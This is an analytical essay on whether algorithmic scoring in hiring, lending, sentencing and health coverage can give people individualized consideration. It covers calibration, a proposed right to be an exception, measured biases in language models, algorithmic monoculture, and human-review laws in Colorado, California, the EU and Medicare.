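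Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it affect all the main definitions of probability, though many philosophers consider it a difficulty only for people who define probability as a frequency. A company therefore can't avoid the problem by calling its score a degree of belief.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration within groups doesn't guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone who receives it. Many writers hold that it does, and that such a score is therefore fair. If 43 percent of the men who score 0.43 stay, and 43 percent of the women, the score is supposed to treat both fairly. Hu replies that each person belongs to many groups, and a score calibrated by sex may be badly off for people with long work histories. Only a perfect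 model could be calibrated within every group, since for any other model one can define a group made up of the people it got wrong. An employer that has checked its model by race and sex still hasn't shown that 0.43 is the right figure for a particular applicant.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference-class problem "is not actually a problem", because one can choose a method that promises calibration on whichever sets matter. That is reasonable for an organization that makes thousands of predictions. If one model gives each of 1,000 recruits a 0.43 probability of staying and another gives each of them 0.70, the number who stay will show that at least one model is wrong. But it is a poor answer to the applicant, who disputes which sets matter. The law sometimes settles that dispute on grounds other than accuracy. In *Manhart*, for example,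 the Supreme Court refused to let a pension plan group employees by sex.

### The right to be an exception

Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan accept that every rule drawn from data will have exceptions. Nobody can list these exceptions in advance, because a decision-maker who could would correct the rule. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, they propose that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule suits the person in front of it, however accurate the rule is on average. It may apply the rule only after using "due care and due diligence" to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception. A cursory look is enough when little is at stake, but when the risk of harm is high, the decision-maker must presume at the start that the person is an exception.

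The standard therefore depends on the harm, and the decision-maker has to meet it for both individualization and uncertainty. Individualization is how much relevant information the rule uses. Uncertainty cannot always be reduced by adding more information. Cen and Raghavan distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and from events that haven't happened yet. They imagine an official who must decide at a baby's birth whether to confine it for life because it might one day commit murder. Even with every fact available that day, the official could not justify confining the baby.

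Epistemic uncertainty can differ between people with the same score. Suppose a lender estimates a 30 percent chance of default for two applicants. The first estimate comes from 2,000 similar borrowers, of whom 600 defaulted, and the second from ten, of whom three defaulted. The data are consistent with a default rate of about 28 to 32 percent for the first group and about 7 to 65 percent for the second. Under the proposed right, the lender could refuse the first applicant if it had good reason to treat 30 percent as too risky, but it would have to find out more about the second before refusing.

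The right would also require the lender to justify its system before using it. The lender would have to assess how a refusal affects people, since losing a home is worse than going without a store card. It would report the model's inputs and test the model on finer groups, because overall accuracy is an average that can hide errors within them. It would also have to show that the model's uncertainty either affects the decision or is reported to the employee who makes it.

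A refused applicant could then contest the decision through a procedure that Cen and Raghavan model on disparate-impact claims. She would show that the lender had neglected one of those duties. The lender could answer that doing better would have taken significant resources or harmed other people disproportionately, and she could respond with a better procedure that avoids both problems. She would not have to prove that she would have repaid, which a refused borrower can never do. The lender could not defend itself by showing that its decision was correct. A court that sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate the right in every case, even when the sentence turned out to be correct.

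Cen and Raghavan apply this to *State v. Loomis*. They object that the Wisconsin court relied on the average accuracy of the COMPAS tool and expected Loomis to find the flaws in his own score. Under their proposal, the state would have had to show that the tool was suitable for him and tell the judge how uncertain his score was. That would have been difficult, because nobody had validated COMPAS for Wisconsin's population.

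The proposal doesn't specify how confident a decision-maker must be, and for the measurement of harm it refers to other work, including the "significant effects" standard in Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the proposal, a lender should look further when the uncertainty is epistemic. When it is aleatoric, looking further won't help, and erring on the side of less harm amounts to a more lenient cut-off for everyone. That may be good policy, but it doesn't involve closer attention to anyone. In bail decisions, it also moves some of the risk to possible victims.

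### Passing doubtful cases to people

To respect such a right, an organization needs to know when a score is unreliable. The simplest method checks how close the prediction is to even odds. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, measure this with Shannon entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the predicted probability. H is 0 when the model treats the outcome as certain and 1 when p is 0.5. If an employer refers every case with an entropy of 0.9 or more, a recruiter sees everyone who scores between about 0.32 and 0.68. The applicant's 0.43 has an entropy of 0.99, so her file would reach a person.

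The system can then hide its prediction and let the recruiter decide unaided, or show the prediction with a warning. Hiding it protects the recruiter from automation bias but also removes help. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested withholding predictions from clinicians diagnosing pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The researchers chose 28 of the model's 135 predictions that the system could withhold, and the model's average accuracy on those 28 was only 10 percent. Withholding them reduced the damage from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more cases of disease. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers knew which predictions were bad.

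Sargeant and colleagues add that a model may be unsure more often about members of groups that banks used to turn away, because lenders often have thinner records on them. Of two equally creditworthy people, one could then get a quick decision and the other a slow manual review that depends on the loan officer. The researchers argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010. They consider a warning legally safer than a hidden prediction but are not certain that warnings improve decisions.

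Entropy also misses some exceptions. Suppose another applicant scores 0.10 and has an equally good letter. His entropy is 0.47, so no recruiter opens his file. The model's confidence about him is based only on the answers it received. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) illustrates such errors with a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. The model can separate the two perfectly by colour, so it will confidently classify a white dog as a cat.

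Other methods look for cases unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the popular versions measure something else. Methods based on uncertainty classify hard cases as unfamiliar, and methods based on distance treat unusual features as a sign that a case doesn't belong. Larger models and more data do not fix this.

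Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases could not single out the applicant with the letter. Any flag is calculated from the recorded facts, and hers are the same as those of the 100 past recruits who gave the same answers. The system must therefore refer everyone with those recorded facts to a recruiter, or no one. She reaches a recruiter only because that group happens to score near the middle.

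Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, ask where people know something a model doesn't. They first sort cases into "indistinguishable" sets, within which no model in a given class has much power to predict who will have which outcome. Then they check whether an expert's predictions within each set are related to the actual outcomes. The method uses the expert's predictions only in the sets where they are.

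The model can only give each of the 100 recruits in the earlier example a prediction of 0.43, which produces a mean squared error of 0.245. If a recruiter reads their letters and marks the 20 who had held a long job, predicting 0.80 for those 20 and 0.34 for the other 80 lowers the error to 0.211, so the employer should send people with these answers to her. In a test on chest X-rays, algorithms beat physicians on average, but physicians' judgment improved the predictions for nearly 30 percent of patients, whom the method could identify in advance. An employer could run the same check only by hiring some people with low scores.

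### Language models that read the whole file

A language model can read the letter. Even if the chain had never hired a safety officer, the model could connect the applicant's duty to refuse unsafe instructions with her answer about following instructions, because it learned from an enormous amount of text about other people and other jobs. Like a recruiter, it draws on generalizations to make that connection.

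Such a model comes closer to the facts sense than any fixed list of inputs. It also resembles holistic assessment, though it may have implicit weights. An admissions office or employer that uses one gives up the consistency of a formula, because a language model's result can depend on the phrasing of the facts. The law professor Jonathan Choi (2025) put questions of legal interpretation to several models and found their answers highly sensitive to wording. If an applicant's prospects change because two honest referees describe the same three years in different words, that variation is noise.

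The models can also treat groups differently. Jiafu An, Difang Huang, Chen Lin and Mingzhu Tai (2025) had five widely used models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names that signalled race and sex. The models gave women higher scores than similar men, and black men lower scores than similar white men. The differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Developers have since replaced those models, so an employer would need to test whichever one it uses. It can do this by rewording a letter or changing a name and running the file again, which it can't do with a recruiter because the recruiter will remember the first version.

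In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant appeared sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges had shown the opposite pattern, while law students had behaved like the model. Rewriting the instructions did not make the model act more like a judge.

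The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a further experiment. Human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

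These results support opposite conclusions in different areas of law. A defendant's likeability shouldn't change what a precedent means, so the model arguably did the better job on the appeal. But in a capital case, a decision-maker that read about a defendant's childhood and gave it no weight would deny him individualized consideration, just as the Texas questions denied it to Johnny Penry. The experiments don't show that a language model would do this, because they didn't involve sentencing, and a model that follows legal rules closely might also follow a rule that tells it to consider mitigating evidence.

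Posner still doubts that AI will replace judges. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, and it learned from published opinions, which justify rulings without revealing everything that moved the judge. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, makes the related objection that even an accurate prediction of what a good judge would decide is a product of correlations, for instance between patterns of syntax in legal texts. Psychologists also doubt people's stated reasons, and Posner's own point implies that judges' opinions are an incomplete guide to why they ruled as they did. Posner's remaining argument is about responsibility. In a case that could go either way, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) concludes that AI should support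 judges without trying to reproduce everything they do.

### One model for every employer

An employer that replaces its recruiters with a model removes much of the noise from its decisions. But if every employer adopts the same model, a rejected applicant loses the chance that another employer would decide differently. Suppose 1,000 suitable people each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 30 percent of them if it uses recruiters but only 10 percent if it uses a model. Suppose also that errors are unrelated between employers that use different recruiters or different models.

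| | Recruiters | Five different models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in 5,000 applications | 1,500 | 500 | 500 |
| People wrongly rejected by all five | 2 | 0 | 100 |

The shared model makes a third as many mistakes as the recruiters and shuts out about 40 times as many people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan 2026) responds to critics including Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who called such systems "algorithmic leviathans" in 2022. Creel and Hellman suggested making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. They think the exclusion is wrong even if the people it affects have no race or sex in common. Such people would have no disparate-impact claim.

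Buying from different vendors may not prevent uniform outcomes if their systems share components. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that such sharing makes outcomes for individuals more uniform. But using the same vendor doesn't guarantee uniformity, since Alidaee and colleagues found almost no relation between the rankings of three models built from one platform's data.

Bommasani and colleagues checked the records of the vendor pymetrics for people rejected everywhere they applied. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received a "do not recommend" every time, as did 4 percent of those who applied to ten. If ten unrelated models each rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, the average rate, only about 2 people in 10,000 would be rejected by all ten. For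 comparison, the researchers looked at an earlier experiment in which 83,000 invented applications were sent to 108 large US companies. There, about as many applicants were rejected everywhere as would be expected by chance.

The pymetrics records don't show whether the repeated rejections were mistakes, because they contain no information on how well the rejected people would have done the job. The comparison is also imperfect, since the researchers had to treat similar invented CVs as one person. But they ran a sample of 939 real applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant passed at least 52. Applicants who were rejected everywhere they applied had not applied to enough positions to reach a model that would pass them. The researchers estimate that someone would need 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below one in a thousand, compared with ten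 if the models were independent.

Raghavan, who proposed the right to be an exception with Cen, is less worried about monoculture than its critics. He and Brian Hedden, a philosopher, point out that a shared model doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without work whether or not the firms share a model. When firms share a ranking, the second-ranked candidate gets a job once the first is hired. If the firms used 90 different rankings, someone who came second in every one could get nothing. A single model also makes bias easier to find, because its ranking alone determines the outcomes.

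This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture causes unemployment, but it helps less with the applicant's complaint about who loses and why. When employers share one ranking, an applicant whom the model underrates ranks low everywhere for the same bad reason. Hedden and Raghavan answer that she might do no better under several models, and that chances have doubtful value when candidates differ in merit. But their reply depends on a fixed number of places. The number of loans, welfare benefits or releases on bail is not fixed, so if every lender refuses a good borrower under the same cut-off, nobody else necessarily gains from the mistake.

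Hedden and Raghavan also concede that using different algorithms can produce better decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan, models two firms that each choose between a private algorithm and a more accurate shared one. Both firms can prefer the shared algorithm and still hire worse people on average than if each had used its own, because two independent algorithms together provide more information. Hedden and Raghavan note that a single algorithm combining many others could do as well, but they aren't sure anyone could build it in practice.

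This objection doesn't defeat the case for reducing noise within a single institution. An offender faces one judge and gains nothing from the leniency of another. An applicant can go to another employer, so differences between employers do protect her. Each employer can be consistent in its own decisions without all of them using the same method. That may become harder as employers turn to language models, because only a few companies make the leading ones. If one of these models treated the applicant's record of refusing unsafe instructions as insubordination, the letter that should have helped her would count against her at every employer that used the model.

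## How regulators can require human judgment

Most legislators have required a person to take part in the decision rather than try to specify how a model should treat an unusual applicant. Their laws differ in when that person looks at the case and what they have to look at. These differences largely determine whether a recruiter would ever find the job applicant's reference letter.

### Review on request in Colorado

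Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, in May 2026. It relies mainly on notice, correction and review. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that it omits the old act's impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and public benefits, and covers job applicants.

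When an automated system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organization has 30 days to describe the system's role. It must also explain how the person can find out which types and sources of personal data the system used. She can then ask for "meaningful human review" by someone with authority to change the decision. The reviewer must:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
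- have training for the task;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it.

If the applicant had applied to a Denver branch of the coffeehouse chain and asked what data the model used, the response would list her test but no references. This would help her more than an explanation of how her test answers produced 0.43, because it would show her that the model never used her letter. The letter is already in her file, so a reviewer who followed the definition would read it.

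But the chain has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". With the average number of applications and the rejection rate found at pymetrics, the hiring vendor, one position would produce about 1,005 rejections. If a tenth of those applicants asked for a review and each took 15 minutes, the employer would spend about 25 hours on one vacancy. A large chain could probably spare that time, but a café with one manager might not be able to.

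Colorado's attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The draft that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published in August let the reviewer choose the kind of review that could change the outcome. In one of its examples, a landlord's system counts rental violations against a tenant without recording that an investigation cleared her. The reviewer has to consider her evidence, because the system lacked important information. In another, a shop's system refuses a customer a store card because her credit score is too low, and the reviewer only confirms that the system worked as expected.

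The job applicant's case fits both examples because the model worked as its designers intended but lacked important information. A recruiter who followed the store-card example would check that the applicant's answers produce 0.43 and close the file. The statute better supports the landlord example, since its duty to consider relevant evidence has no exception for systems that work properly.

The August draft also treated a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review. A regulator who relied on that sign would credit a reviewer who reversed decisions at random. The attorney general has since revised the draft.

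In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) sets out the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objections to the revised draft rules of 6 October. Under these rules, the attorney general presumes that a system's output influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision agrees with it. Crenshaw objects that the presumption covers a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently. He is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, but an employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently considered substantial information, and only the employer has that evidence.

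Crenshaw also omits the duties to consider evidence and not to default to the output when he describes the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override. His point about cost is better supported, because the attorney general's office had published no estimate of what compliance would cost businesses. At the public hearing on 26 October, EPIC, a privacy group, argued for stronger rules.

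Only the attorney general can enforce the act. If a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the organization 60 days to fix it before he sues, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, half of which falls before the law takes effect, assuming it would need less than half of one extra employee. If a reviewer glanced at an applicant's score and confirmed it, the applicant could complain to the attorney general's office but could not sue under the act.

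### Corroboration before dismissal in California

From 1 July 2027, California's Senate Bill 947 bars employers from disciplining or dismissing employees based solely on an automated system. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision before acting on it. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) describes the bill as the first law of its kind in the United States.

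The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, lets this person corroborate the system's output using either the data behind it or other relevant information, such as personnel files and interviews with witnesses. If the person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

Letting the reviewer rely on the system's own data weakens the check considerably. Suppose the coffeehouse chain's software recommends dismissing a barista who clocked in late five times, each time because her manager had sent her to buy milk before her shift. A reviewer who looks at the time-clock records will find five late clock-ins, which is all the corroboration the law requires. He will learn about the milk only if he asks the manager or the barista. An earlier draft would have made him look further. It required an "independent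 investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis from June 2026.

Legislators narrowed the bill in other ways too. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier versions let workers sue for damages and also covered "deactivation", the step Uber took against its drivers in Europe. Under the final text, the state labor commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a proper check costs an employer $25 in staff time, skipping it saves money unless the chance of being caught and fined exceeds 5 percent. That estimate leaves out lawyers' fees and the punitive damages that prosecutors can seek. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

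The law has two advantages over Colorado's. Employees don't need to ask for the check, so it also protects those who would never complain. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

SB 947 does not cover job applicants. If California extended it to hiring, a recruiter could corroborate the applicant's score of 0.43 by rereading her 42 answers. The law would not require him to open her file. If he did and read the letter, he could find the score incomplete, and the chain could no longer use it.

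### Oversight built into the system

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems, including software that filters job applications, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it in a particular case, and stop the system. An employer that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the Act generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

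These duties do not apply yet. A separate amendment, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 14 gives overseers the means to intervene but doesn't specify which cases they must examine. The chain could buy a system with a clear display and an override button, train its recruiters about automation bias, and still show them only the applicant's score. It would help if the vendor's instructions stated that the model ignores references and past jobs. That warning would be more useful than the general ones Wisconsin's judges receive about COMPAS, because a recruiter would know what to look for in the file.

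Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation after certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk system, if the decision significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a person made the final decision, so a company can't avoid it by adding a recruiter to the process. But it doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision, so the chain would not have to read the letter if the applicant sent it in after learning that her score had counted against her.

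National authorities will enforce the Act's duties on high-risk systems and can fine companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A rejected applicant can complain to these authorities.

### A decision on the patient's own record

American rules on health coverage go furthest in specifying what a decision must be based on. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the government insurance programme for older and disabled people. Since 2024, a federal rule has required these plans to consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary. A physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review a refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it.

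The federal agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 that plans may use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions. But a plan breaks the rule if it uses an algorithm that determines coverage from a larger data set instead of the individual patient's record. Suppose a model predicts that a woman recovering from a broken hip will need 17 days in a nursing home, because similar patients did. On day 17, her notes show that she still cannot climb stairs, and she lives alone on the third floor. The plan may use the prediction for planning, but may not end her coverage based on the prediction alone.

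California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies a similar rule to state-regulated health insurers. Their software may not base a decision "solely on a group dataset" and must take account of the patient's own clinical history and circumstances. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. State regulators can inspect the tools, and insurers must periodically review the tools' performance.

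The ban on relying solely on group data is less clear than it looks. As Schauer would point out, a doctor's note that a patient cannot climb stairs matters only because of what has happened to other patients who could not. An insurer could also feed the patient's history into the model, which would then use both her record and group data. The requirement that a clinician read the record and decide is easier to apply, and it combines two senses of individualized consideration, attention to the facts of the person's case and judgment by a human.

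A hiring law of this kind would give the applicant the best chance, because the chain could not reject her until a recruiter had considered her file, including the letter. But at 15 minutes for each of the 1,005 rejections per vacancy, a recruiter would need about 251 hours, or more than six working weeks. Health plans can more easily afford this kind of review because they already employ clinicians, and because a single refusal may concern care worth thousands of dollars. The patient's doctor has usually also written notes on the question the plan must decide.

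Data from Medicare Advantage also suggest that many errors may remain when refusals are reviewed only if someone appeals. KFF, a health policy research organization, found that the plans wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 percent of these refusals, and the plans reversed 81.7 percent of the appealed refusals at least in part. The plans therefore reversed about 306,000 refusals, while about 2.8 million were never appealed. People probably appeal the strongest cases, so most of the other refusals may have been right. But if only one in ten of those was wrong, about 280,000 errors remained, nearly as many as the refusals reversed on appeal.

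Some of these refusals didn't involve an algorithm, and a reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was careless, since a doctor may have later sent in a missing document. Still, the figures weaken Huq's worry that rights of review mainly attract undeserving claimants. The larger problem in this programme seems to be that too few people with good claims appeal.

| | Colorado | California, SB 947 | EU, Article 14 | Health coverage |
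|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does a person step in? | After a bad outcome, on request | Before discipline or dismissal | While the system is in use | Before a refusal |
| Must he look beyond the model's data? | Yes, at available evidence | No | No | Yes, at the patient's record |
| Who enforces it? | Attorney general | Labor commissioner and public prosecutors | National authorities | Health insurance regulators |
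| Would the same design find the letter? | If she asks and the review is commercially reasonable | Only by chance | Only by chance | Yes, if the recruiter reads the file |

Medicare Advantage patients can also challenge a plan's decision without depending on a regulator. If a plan rejects an appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask again. None of the other laws in the table provides for outside review of an individual case in this way.

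### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requirements of this kind can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some state explicitly that officials may depart from the algorithm, and some require meaningful human input. All of them are based on the assumption that people can recognize and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which Green argues the evidence mostly contradicts.

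If he is right, the policies protect people less than they appear to. They also legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can answer doubts about its algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, the court approved COMPAS despite its known weaknesses, partly because judges could use their discretion. Without that discretion to rely on, the court would have had to decide whether such a tool belonged in sentencing at all.

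Human oversight also shifts blame to the person overseeing the system. A vendor can claim that its software only advises, and the agency can hold the official responsible for the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Workday's argument that recruiters make the decisions would have the same effect in hiring, since each recruiter would be responsible for a ranking they didn't design and couldn't inspect.

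Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight it plans to rely on. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County recognized many faulty scores, so people can sometimes oversee an algorithm. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency in a similar position could present its evidence. His approach is harder to apply to private companies, because no elected body approves a coffeehouse chain's hiring software. A regulator could still require vendors to file the same evidence before they sell a system.

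Evidence about averages can also miss errors in individual cases. A trial might show that recruiters and the model choose better staff together than either does alone, even though every recruiter in the trial overlooked letters like the applicant's. Testing can keep a bad system out of use, but anyone a good system misjudges still needs a way to object.

### The case for a right to contest

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, two American law professors, defend a right to contest AI decisions in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They want it in addition to rules that govern whole systems. They draw on the American tradition of due process, in which a hearing serves several purposes besides accuracy, such as treating the person as someone the decision-maker owes an answer and making the use of power visible and open to challenge. Green's evidence that reviewers miss errors therefore weakens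 the accuracy argument for contestation but not the others.

Huq gives participation little weight, so his disagreement with those who value it more is about whether a hearing that changes few outcomes is worth its cost. The answer may be different for a prison sentence than for a store card, and the proposed right to be an exception would allow for that because its standard is based on harm.

Kaminski and Urban also show that a bare right to contest can mean very little. They compare existing procedures by how precise their rules are and whether they give people substantive grounds for winning. American law on credit-card billing errors sets precise rules: a customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the card company must normally acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and settle it within two billing cycles. The statute also gives customers substantive grounds by defining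 what counts as an error. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, gives people a right to contest a decision without specifying the procedure or when they should succeed.

Colorado's August draft would have given the applicant an answer with specific reasons within 45 days, but it set no standard for the result. A recruiter could read the letter, write that three years in a warehouse did not persuade him, and reject her again. A substantive standard might require the employer to reconsider unless it could explain why the new fact did not change the estimate that she would leave.

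Kaminski, Rebecca Crootof and W. Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that legislators often add a person to an automated process without deciding what that person should do. The person might correct errors, give people a respectful hearing, take responsibility or slow the process down. These tasks call for different working conditions. A recruiter who hears complaints needs time with each applicant, while one who catches errors needs to learn how their past overrides turned out.

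This distinction lets a regulator accept much of what both sides argue. The regulator can require a hearing because people are entitled to an answer, without counting the hearing as evidence that the system is safe to use.

### Testing and recording human judgment

Regulators could require organizations to test the reviewer and the system together, as researchers did in the bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. If an employer knows the outcomes of 100 overrides and 60 were right, the true rate is likely between about 50 and 70 percent, so even 100 outcomes are barely enough to show that the overrides beat the break-even rate of 50 percent. A small employer will never collect that many, but a vendor could pool results from hundreds of clients and spread the cost. The vendor would also need some clients to invite a few randomly chosen people they would normally reject, to see how they do.

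Recording overrides and the reasons for them costs much less. Colorado's August draft would have required a written justification whether the reviewer confirmed, changed or overrode the decision. If reviewers have to give reasons only when they disagree, agreeing is easier, as it was for the Polish job-centre clerks. These records can also help improve the model. If 20 recruiters invite low-scoring applicants because of long service in an earlier job, the vendor can start collecting that information from every applicant.

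A noise audit tests whether a person's result depends on who reviewed her case. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent. A chain could give each of 50 files to two recruiters, without telling them which files were being reviewed twice. This would take about 12 extra hours. If the recruiters disagreed about 15 of the 50, an applicant's chances would depend heavily on which recruiter opened her file. But the audit cannot detect a mistake that all the recruiters make.

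Regulators could also limit overrides to listed grounds. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, so anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. A list for hiring might allow an override when:

- the recorded data are wrong;
- a documented fact that the model did not have bears on the outcome;
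- a documented circumstance changes what a recorded answer means.

The applicant's letter would qualify on the last two grounds, but a recruiter's feeling that someone seemed keen would not. The binding federal sentencing guidelines limited judges' departures in a similar way. Under such a list, Virginia's judges could have spared young offenders with high risk scores only if legislators had made youth a ground for leniency, so legislators would have had to decide the question openly. A reviewer could still present a hunch as one of the permitted grounds. Requiring reviewers to cite a document and then auditing a sample would make this harder, though none of the field studies of overrides tested such a system.

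Some uses are wrong even if a person checks them, and for these a ban is better than oversight. Since February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited most systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices. Xinhua reports that California restricted surveillance of this kind on the same day Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947. SB 947 forbids employers from using automated systems to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against them. If an employer uses software to find and dismiss likely union members, accurate predictions do more harm, and a manager who confirmed them would only help the employer.

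The coffeehouse chain's model is different, because an employer may legitimately want to know which applicants will stay. Banning such models would leave every application to recruiters. One recruiter might read the applicant's letter, but another might reject her without recording why.
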